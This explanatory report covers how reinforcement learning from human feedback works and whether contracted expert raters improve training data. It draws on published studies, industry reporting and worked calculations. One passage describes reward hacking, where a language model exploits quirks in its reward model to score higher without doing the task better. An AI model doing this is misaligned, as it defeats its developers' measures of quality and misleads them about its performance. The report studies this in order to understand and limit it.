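# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: can contracted raters supply expert-quality training data?

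## How does human feedback train a language model, and who is hired to give it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models can already write fluent text. The people who judge the outputs are called raters. Most work on contract, many through companies that sell training data to AI developers. For years most raters were crowdworkers, drawn from a general pool, who had shown no particular knowledge of the subjects the model was writing about, such as medicine or law. Since about 2024 developers have also been hiring doctors, lawyers, bankers and scientists, hoping to build models that can do large parts of those people's jobs. How much developers get for their money depends on whether these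 professionals apply their real skill to the data and on what the training procedure can do with their judgments.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, teaching it to predict what comes next. This gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it a good assistant, since the most likely continuation of a question on the internet may be another question, a joke or a wrong answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in GPT-3. OpenAI named the resulting model InstructGPT and released ChatGPT later the same year.

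OpenAI's first step was supervised fine-tuning. Raters wrote demonstrations, or answers for the model to imitate, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, most of which the raters wrote themselves. Demonstrations for the raters' own prompts averaged 38 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is a sentence or two.

Raters next ranked outputs from best to worst, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a preference label, a record of which output the rater liked better. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, on these labels to predict which of two outputs a rater would prefer.

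Only the last step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looked at these answers during training. The reward model's scores took the place of human ratings, so a few dozen raters could influence training on far more text than they could read.

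Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human feedback is most useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert also points out that the winner of a comparison need not be correct, only better than the alternative, which is a limit that matters for professional work.

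Judged by raters' preferences, the procedure worked very well. Raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of these raters had also provided the preferences used to train InstructGPT, but a new group who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate.

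### One comparison in numbers

A preference label has no units, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Every output gets a single number r, its reward, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

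P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, which rises to 88% for a lead of 2 and 95% for a lead of 3. The predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change them. OpenAI fixed the zero point by setting the average reward of the demonstrations to 0.

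Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure medication. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can weaken the medication's effect and strain the kidneys, and it recommends asking a pharmacist. Answer B confidently says there is nothing to worry about. A partly trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2, perhaps because earlier raters liked confident prose. A's score is 0.8 lower, so the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)), or 31%.

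Now suppose a rater picks A. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, here −ln(0.31), or 1.17. Training then raises A's reward and lowers B's in proportion to the shortfall in the prediction, 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been only 0.37 and the shortfall 0.31, and training would have widened B's lead. The formula has no term for whether the rater knows any pharmacology, so a pharmacist's label carries the same weight as one from someone who found B nicer to read.

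Raters' disagreements affect the reward model's scores in the same way. If seven raters in ten choose A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The reward model therefore learns to score A modestly higher, whether the other three raters had different tastes or made a mistake.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, checked how well such scores match real choices by plotting the reward model's accuracy against the gap between the two responses' scores. For a reward model trained on helpfulness labels alone, the points lay very close to the Bradley-Terry curve. The match held for outputs like those in the training data but broke down when reinforcement learning drove scores much higher.

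To trace the breakdown, they split their labels in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score highly on the first reward model and scored its answers with the second. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. The language model had started to exploit quirks of the first reward model. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing the task better.

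To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximise, on average, is:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β = 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3 and the penalty is 0.3, so a reward of 1.2 falls to 0.9. An answer with a reward of 1.0 whose probability has not changed keeps the full 1.0 and scores higher. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that raters have seen. InstructGPT's objective also had a term that mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because without it the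 model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

Another remedy is to keep collecting new ratings. Anthropic retrained its reward model and language model roughly every week and gave the new versions to its crowdworkers, so that new labels covered the current model's answers. Lambert counts this need for labels on a model's own recent output among the main difficulties of the method. Preference data goes out of date as the model changes, so developers have to keep buying ratings. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which still requires comparisons but uses them to adjust the language model directly.

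### Two ways to pick raters in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Ouyang and colleagues describe a four-part screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The test did not cover professional knowledge. The researchers then gave successful candidates detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

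These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while an unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening test may have selected for tact, but it did not visibly make raters more consistent. The instructions also changed midway. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI therefore assessed the finished product by different priorities from those the reward model had learned.

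Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took a looser approach and chose to let crowdworkers mostly decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed that group by reading their conversations with the model, guessing that people who wrote well and kept a discussion interesting would also judge well. They did not use the workers' labels to select them. They later added people from Upwork, whom they could pay by the hour.

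When the researchers did check the labels, they agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, on a choice between two options where guessing would give 50%. They called this agreement poor. They had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but had not expected them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

Even so, the models improved, perhaps because fitting one model to many thousands of labels averages out individual slips. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. But averaging cannot remove an error that most raters share. Anthropic's reward model made three confident mistakes on a separate test, each time preferring a polished, subtly misleading answer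 to an honest admission of ignorance. One of those answers explained the US presidential election but gave the wrong number of electors. Most people would need to look up that number, and they would not know what to check in a tax opinion or a radiology report.

The two companies were in effect asking their raters for different things. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) separates three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, which calls for people who judge as the designers would. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks, which calls for people who know the subject. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave, which calls for a representative sample.

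OpenAI's screening, with its agreement targets, fits the first role. Anthropic relied on crowdworkers' own sense of helpfulness, which is closer to the second, though 20 prolific workers are a small sample of any community. A cardiologist hired to judge answers about heart disease provides evidence about facts. The 2022 method of quality control works less well in that case, because researchers who could check the cardiologist's labels themselves would have little need to hire one. Developers therefore have to rely more on credentials and on experts checking each other.

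### Scoring by rubric, by test and by simulated workplace

By early 2025, people in the industry were worried about a plateau. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers, writes in *You Could Be Next* (2026) that training on rated answers had made chatbots sound intelligent without making them dependable enough for real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers began trying to score other kinds of work just as reliably, and the rest of this report uses four terms from that effort.

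A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check of correctness. A unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one) provides such a score, as does a proof checker in mathematics. The check can be simple, as in Lambert's example of a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Once written, the check can score any number of attempts without a rater.

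A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. For a hospital discharge letter, it might award five points for stating the new drug and its dose, award eight for warning about a dangerous interaction, and deduct ten for an invented test result. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam. The expert lists what a good letter contains, and the developer can then have thousands of attempts marked against that list.

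The grader is whatever assigns the score during training. It may be a simple program that runs tests, or a language model that checks which of the rubric's criteria an answer meets.

An RL environment is a simulated workplace or piece of software with tasks and a grader. The model learns there by trial and error, working through many steps such as searching a mailbox, correcting a spreadsheet and sending a reply. Mercor, one of the largest data companies, bought a firm in 2026 whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose, according to Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

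All of these are used in the same last step of training. The grader's score replaces r in the objective above, and the algorithm trains the model to produce whatever outputs score higher.

### The contracted workforce in 2026

Scale AI had built its business on hundreds of thousands of people around the world who labelled data for self-driving cars, online shops and chatbots. In early 2024 it approached Mercor, a much smaller company, with an unusual order for 1,200 software engineers. Three 19-year-olds had founded Mercor the year before to match overseas engineers with technology firms through automated interviews. Orders like this turned it into a supplier of training data (Dzieza and Field, *Feeding the machine*, 2025).

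Mercor competes with Surge AI, Handshake and Turing. Surge AI, like Scale, supplied the people who wrote and rated answers for early chatbots, and it now advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake spent its first decade as a job site for college graduates. Turing also sells the work of white-collar professionals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all been customers of Mercor.

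Much of what developers buy is a set of linked documents: a prompt, the ideal response to it (the trade term is "golden output") and the rubric that defines that response. One person writes all three, which can take several hours. Other people review the rubric or apply it to a model's answers. Some contracts also ask for a "reasoning trace", in which the expert explains every step towards the golden output in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Because a developer learns little from tasks its model can already do, many projects accept only "stumpers", requests that make the current model fail. One worker Dzieza interviewed was trying to stump models with requests for inventory dashboards and found it surprisingly hard.

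The most elaborate projects build imaginary companies. Mercor puts a group of bankers, lawyers or consultants together, gives them email accounts, calendars and chat software, and asks them to role-play a real team and produce a hundred or more documents. In one case they played a team at a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the slides, minutes and forecasts to set tasks that a model working inside the imaginary company cannot complete, and writes the rubrics for grading them.

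Preference labels are still on sale as well. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries, at around $500,000 for a small one. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches while the two sides sort out the instructions, and has to reserve people for sought-after subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance. From the rater's side this means work that arrives in bursts. (What that does to the data is a subject for later.)

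The size of the workforce is hard to determine because the companies count different things. Three sources give the figure 30,000 for Mercor, but they define it differently. In Angelo (2026), *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*, a spokesperson gave it as the number of contractors hired in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Dzieza gives it as the number of professionals working in a given week, and Lora Kelley, in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), as the number Mercor pays every day. In November 2026 Foody wrote of more than five million experts "in our network getting paid" to train models. That can't be a count of people with current work, because Mercor was paying out a little over $4 million a day in August, which would be less than a dollar a day each. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates",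 a category that includes a great many people who have never practised a profession.

Pay varies just as much. In January 2026 Mercor's listings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and the company said its average was $86. It has also paid poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The $1,000 an hour in the Advisor Perspectives headline is far above any of these rates.

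Four million dollars a day split among 30,000 people is about $133 each. At $86 an hour, that pays for roughly an hour and a half of work per person per day, or about three hours at half that rate. Some contractors work 40 hours a week or more and others about ten, so the typical expert on the platform probably does this on the side or between jobs.

The older kind of work continues. In 2025, about 5,000 people on a single Mercor project for Meta tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. One was an illustrator in her fifties who had lost most of her usual commissions. Mercor closed the project in November and invited its workers to a new one, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour.

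## What does a comparison teach a model that an expert's own answer does not?

A developer who hires a cardiologist for an hour can ask them to write demonstration answers or to judge answers the model has already written. A demonstration contains much more detail because it specifies every word of a reply, whereas a preference label between two replies carries at most one bit of information. But the label is about the model's own output, so it shows which of the model's habits to train away, which a demonstration does not. Judgments can also help a model surpass the cardiologist, who may recognise a better answer than they would have written.

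### Copying an answer and choosing one

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a demonstration, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this method doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and an unimportant choice between synonyms, and that it trains the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. With enough data, the model's answers come to resemble the mix of answers its demonstrators wrote. Hiring better demonstrators improves the mix, but the method doesn't push the model beyond it.

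A model can still beat its individual demonstrators when their mistakes differ, because the most common answer is then usually the right one. Developers can also give more weight to reliable people. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate each crowdworker's reliability while learning from their labels. The method treats a label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and it discounts workers whose labels look like guesses. They tested it on three collections of comments and film reviews that crowdworkers of very uneven quality had sorted into categories. It was on average 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. But it needs a fixed list of possible labels, so it doesn't apply directly to a cardiologist's letter.

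In selection, the model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and the developer trains the model on its own highest-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning does much the same thing in many small steps, making answers that score well more likely.

### The best of 16

Suppose a model writes 16 reports on the same X-ray, and their quality on a 100-point scale is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 16 such reports is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge who always picks the best report will get one that scores about 78 on average.

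A real judge, whether a rater or a reward model, gives scores that only partly track quality. Call the correlation between score and quality ρ. If both are normally distributed together, a report whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above average. The top score among 16 is still 1.77 standard deviations up, which gives:

expected gain = ρ × 1.77 × (standard deviation of quality)

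With ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.88 standard deviations, half the perfect judge's gain, and the chosen report is worth about 69. The table gives the gain in standard deviations for other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Perfect judge | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |

If a radiologist's own reports average 70, a model that imitated them perfectly would also average 70. Selection takes the model to 78 with the perfect judge but only to 69 with the weaker one, and the two methods do equally well at a correlation of about 0.57. Rater quality therefore limits selection just as demonstrator quality limits imitation. At a correlation of 0.5, the developer would need nearly 3,000 reports to match what a perfect judge gets from 16. Averaging the scores of four such raters would raise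 the correlation to 0.76, provided their mistakes are independent.

A developer can also repeat the process, since a model trained on its winning attempts starts the next round from a higher average quality. This works only while the attempts still differ in quality. It also assumes that the judge's errors are random, which they are not under reward hacking (covered in a later section).

The case for selection depends on judging being easier than doing, but how much easier varies by task. Most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but checking a radiology report means reading the scan again. Putting answers side by side also doesn't seem to help much in itself. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies, once by rating each reply separately and once by choosing between the two. Agreement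 on which reply was better had a kappa of 0.38 from the separate ratings and 0.40 from the direct choices, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Early results: summaries, instructions and a thousand good answers

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested selection against imitation on Reddit, where people often end a long post with a one-line summary. They gathered about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models to reproduce those summaries. They then applied RLHF, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries.

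Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only by imitation, to the posters' 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 65% after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Raters gave full marks to 45% of that model's summaries, 23% of the posters', and 20% of those from an imitation-only model of the same size.

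So a model had outperformed the people who wrote its demonstrations, though they were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, not professional editors. Collecting the preference labels also took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers could not afford an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from the extra paid work rather than from the use of comparisons.

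InstructGPT showed the same pattern on a much wider range of requests. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. Raters preferred InstructGPT, which had also gone through RLHF, 73.4% of the time. Here too, the preferred model had more training data, because it was trained on comparisons as well as demonstrations.

The demonstrations were still worth having, because a modest number that matched what customers wanted did more than a far larger number of examples of other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned two other copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks. These copies won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against the baseline, which was trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The public collections were mostly tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification, while customers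 mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *LIMA* how few demonstrations a developer needs. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of these came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers judged the model's answers at least as good as those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, an RLHF model, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The models also differed in pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data.

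The smaller experiments in the same work are more informative for a buyer of training data. A 7-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, but filtering the examples for quality raised its average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 example dialogues to the 1,000 answers raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them which format to use.

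That conclusion holds better for style than for skills. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on the LIMA set with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task, such as school mathematics problems. The model trained on the task examples did far better on that task. Crowdworkers comparing replies to everyday prompts would notice tone and layout first, which probably made LIMA's 1,000 examples look more adequate than they were.

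InstructGPT's fine-tuned models got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the data, yet raters liked their outputs better as training continued. Zhou and colleagues saw the same with LIMA. Evidently, how closely a model matches its demonstrators is a poor measure of how good its answers are.

### How much of the advantage comes from having many attempts?

By 2025 a popular slogan among researchers was that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) gives some evidence for this from inside the models, reporting that fine-tuning quickly adds specialised features, while reinforcement learning changes the original model's features more gradually and preserves most of them.

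But the usual comparisons of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning gave reinforcement learning more to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well at mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

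During reinforcement learning, however, the model had made eight attempts at every problem. When the researchers fine-tuned on as many correct solutions as those attempts had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. When they also included wrong attempts, for about 138,000 in total, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning. Wrong attempts may have helped because they often contain sound intermediate steps. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model, but this still required reinforcement learning first.

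The variety of methods in the solutions seems to explain much of this. Hou and colleagues identified 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and the fine-tuned models used those methods to solve problems outside mathematics.

Buying one polished expert answer per prompt corresponds to the weakest condition in the experiment. Having several experts solve the same case in different ways might be more useful than having each expert solve a different case. However, the experiment used only solutions written by models, and those from a model similar to the learner worked better than those from a stronger but less similar one. Human experts write even less like the learner, so their solutions might help less.

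### HealthBench: physicians against the models they help to train

All this assumes that the expert can write a better answer than the model. Medicine offers unusually good evidence on whether that is still true. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. For each one, a model writes a reply and a grader marks it against a rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*). The conversations span 26 specialties and average about 108 words. About 85% are in English, and most are synthetic.

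The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. The grader is another model, GPT-4.1. OpenAI checked it against more than 60,000 physician judgments on 34 shared criteria and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated part of the check and got almost the same figure.

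OpenAI also had physicians write replies, some on their own and some by editing a model's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, while physicians working alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, were scoring above the physicians. Over roughly the same period, the top score of an OpenAI model rose from 0.32, for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to 0.60, for o3.

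A low score here does not necessarily mean poor medicine. OpenAI noted that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a separate experiment, doctors answering patients' questions unaided wrote about 90 characters on average, compared with about 335 when they started from a model's draft. HealthBench has nearly ten criteria per conversation, too many to cover in 90 characters. The doctors in that experiment changed only 34 of 144 drafts, and one left an answer alone because it was "not completely wrong".

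Physicians still scored below the models when they had unlimited time and access to the web. On HealthBench Professional, a harder test that OpenAI published in April 2026, they scored 43.7, against 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside a product built for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI wrote the test and sells the winning product, but about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to make models fail, and the hardest conversations were deliberately over-represented, which should have counted against the models.

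The criteria themselves are fairly sound. *Position* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, using a model and some manual checks. It found that the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. Another 150 criteria concerned matters such as formatting.

In HealthBench, therefore, experts judged better than they wrote. Physicians set the grading criteria, and models' replies met more of them than physicians' own replies did. A rubric can reward only the merits its writers listed, so the scores may undervalue a good doctor's short answer. They still suggest that a developer who pays physicians for ordinary chat replies could be buying demonstrations that are worse, by the developer's own measure, than its model's replies.

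Even a physician who sees the model's draft may do worse than the model alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, help from a model substantially improved physicians' performance but left it below the model's own. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone. Combining them works best when they make different mistakes.

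### When demonstrations are still worth buying

Developers have already changed how they spend on human data. Lambert writes that early post-training relied heavily on carefully written human answers, and that human data is now used mainly for prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Contracts that accept only "stumpers" similarly steer experts towards tasks where their own answer has a good chance of being better than the model's. A buyer can cheaply check whether the experts' answers are better by mixing them with the model's and having other experts mark them all blind.

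Demonstrations are most clearly needed for skills the model never attempts, because selecting among a model's attempts can only reinforce what those attempts contain. If a model succeeds once in 20 tries, a batch of 16 contains at least one success 56% of the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000, the figure is 1.6%. When every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and provide no signal for training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization (2025)* notes that reinforcement learning that doesn't start from strong demonstrations often stalls in harder domains where fine-tuning does well.

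The same thing can happen less visibly when a model always makes the same omission. The developers of the medical model in *Cura 1T* (2026) sampled several replies to each HealthBench conversation and found that the best scored little higher than the average, mostly because the replies left out required points. In the terms of the earlier example, the standard deviation was too small for selection to gain much. They then trained the model to imitate examples of corrected behaviour, built from rubrics and principles. These examples supplied what selection could not find and raised the model's score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601, but some replies became much worse and the developers discarded that version. After they removed boilerplate from the examples and shortened the training, the score reached 0.634.

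Demonstrations are also useful for teaching long procedures. If a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, it completes a 30-step task about 4% of the time, and a batch of 16 attempts contains a success about half the time. For a 60-step task, the chance that the batch contains a success is about 3%. A score at the end also doesn't show which step went wrong, whereas a demonstration gives the model something to learn from at every step.

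This works only if the training data includes the reasoning steps. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems. Training on finished solutions alone raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 14.7% to 17.0%, while including the full reasoning raised it to 66.0%. Training on reasoning traces from a toy arithmetic game raised it to 41.7% and also improved the model's coding, probably because the traces contained general habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end. Training on a set of low-quality solutions cut the coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

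Models produced these traces, so they are only indirect support for contracts that ask experts to write out their reasoning. Still, the results suggest that an accountant's abandoned approaches and checks may be more useful to a developer than the finished spreadsheet. They also support careful work over volume, since training eight times on 2,500 examples gave better results on most tests than training once on 20,000, with the number of training steps held equal. Ren and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the traces without the reasoning, and that training on traces made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

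House style needs the fewest examples of the three. Thirty dialogues were enough to transform LIMA's conversation, and Zhou and colleagues found that as few as six examples could determine whether a model managed a complex text structure. A law firm that wants its memos in a particular order and tone could probably teach a model this with a few dozen good ones. The demonstrator cannot be worse than the model here, because the firm's own memos define what counts as right.

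## How well do non-experts judge expert work, and how far do experts agree?

The average score from several cheap raters can match one good rater's score, but only if the cheap raters make different mistakes. A developer who buys crowdworkers' ratings of medical or legal answers is assuming that they do. Hiring doctors and lawyers instead costs several times as much per hour, and the developer gets less for the money if two doctors often disagree about the same answer.

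### Four strangers for one expert

The classic evidence in favour of crowds comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk to redo five labelling jobs that experts had already done. In one job, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and fear, and for how positive or negative it was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total.

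The researchers scored each person by the correlation between their ratings and the average rating of a panel of experts. Across the six emotions, a single expert's ratings correlated 0.58 with those of the other experts, and a single worker's correlated 0.42. On average, it took the averaged ratings of four workers to match one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise needed nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, at 0.69 compared with the expert's 0.71.

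Workers did about as well on the other tasks. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, the majority vote of ten workers matched the official answer 89.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items. When they judged which sense of "president" a passage used, their majority vote differed from the experts' key only once, by nine votes to one. The workers were right in that case, because the key had listed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

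Snow and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that they thought untrained people could learn easily, such as recognizing anger in a headline. The experts were also easy to match on this task because they agreed only moderately with each other. Neither condition is likely to hold for a tax opinion, where a crowdworker may not know what a mistake would look like.

### When voting works and when it stops working

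Suppose five raters each decide whether an answer is correct, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are. There are ten ways for exactly three to be right, five ways for exactly four and one way for all five, so the probability is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The majority vote of five mediocre raters is therefore right about 84% of the time. With thirteen raters this rises to 94%, and with enough raters the majority is almost never wrong. This result goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who applied it to juries.

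This depends on raters being right more often than wrong on every item. Suppose instead that they are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items and only 30% of the time on the rest, which might be answers that sound authoritative but contain an error only a specialist would spot. Their average accuracy is still 70%, so a quality check on individual raters would not distinguish this case from the first one, but voting gives very different results in the two cases.

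| Votes per item | Right 70% of the time on every item | Right 80% on most items, 30% on a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 13 | 94% | 81% |
| 21 | 97% | 80% |

Extra votes reduce accuracy on the difficult fifth of items. One rater is right 30% of the time on these items, but the majority of five is right only 16% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer raters already tend to give. Overall accuracy peaks at just under 81% with 13 votes, then falls towards 80%, the level at which the majority is right on all the easy items and wrong on all the difficult ones.

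The same calculation suggests a better use of the money, which is to have one expert who is right 90% of the time judge the difficult fifth of the items and five crowdworkers vote on each of the rest. Overall accuracy then rises to 93%. The buyer would have to know which items are difficult, though, and the crowdworkers' votes are an unreliable guide. In this example, all five raters agree on about 30% of the items, and roughly one in nine of those verdicts is wrong.

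### What a better label is worth

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much more to pay for a more accurate rater. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and a rater picks the right one with probability p, the label carries this many bits of information:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The information in a yes-or-no label ranges from zero bits for a coin toss to one bit for a label that is always right. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, about four and a half times the 0.12 bits in one that is right 70% of the time. If an expert with 90% accuracy works as fast as a crowdworker with 70% accuracy, the expert is better value at up to about four and a half times the crowdworker's wage. Mercor's reported average of $86 an hour is about four times the $21 it paid people to tag Instagram videos, so even on these generous assumptions the expert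 would be only slightly better value.

That figure applies when the buyer spreads the cheap labels over different items and a reward model averages out the mistakes. If the buyer instead needs one particular item to be right, such as a question in a test for comparing models, an expert is worth up to nine times the crowdworker's wage. Repeated votes on one item partly duplicate each other, so it takes nine votes at 70% accuracy to reach 90%.

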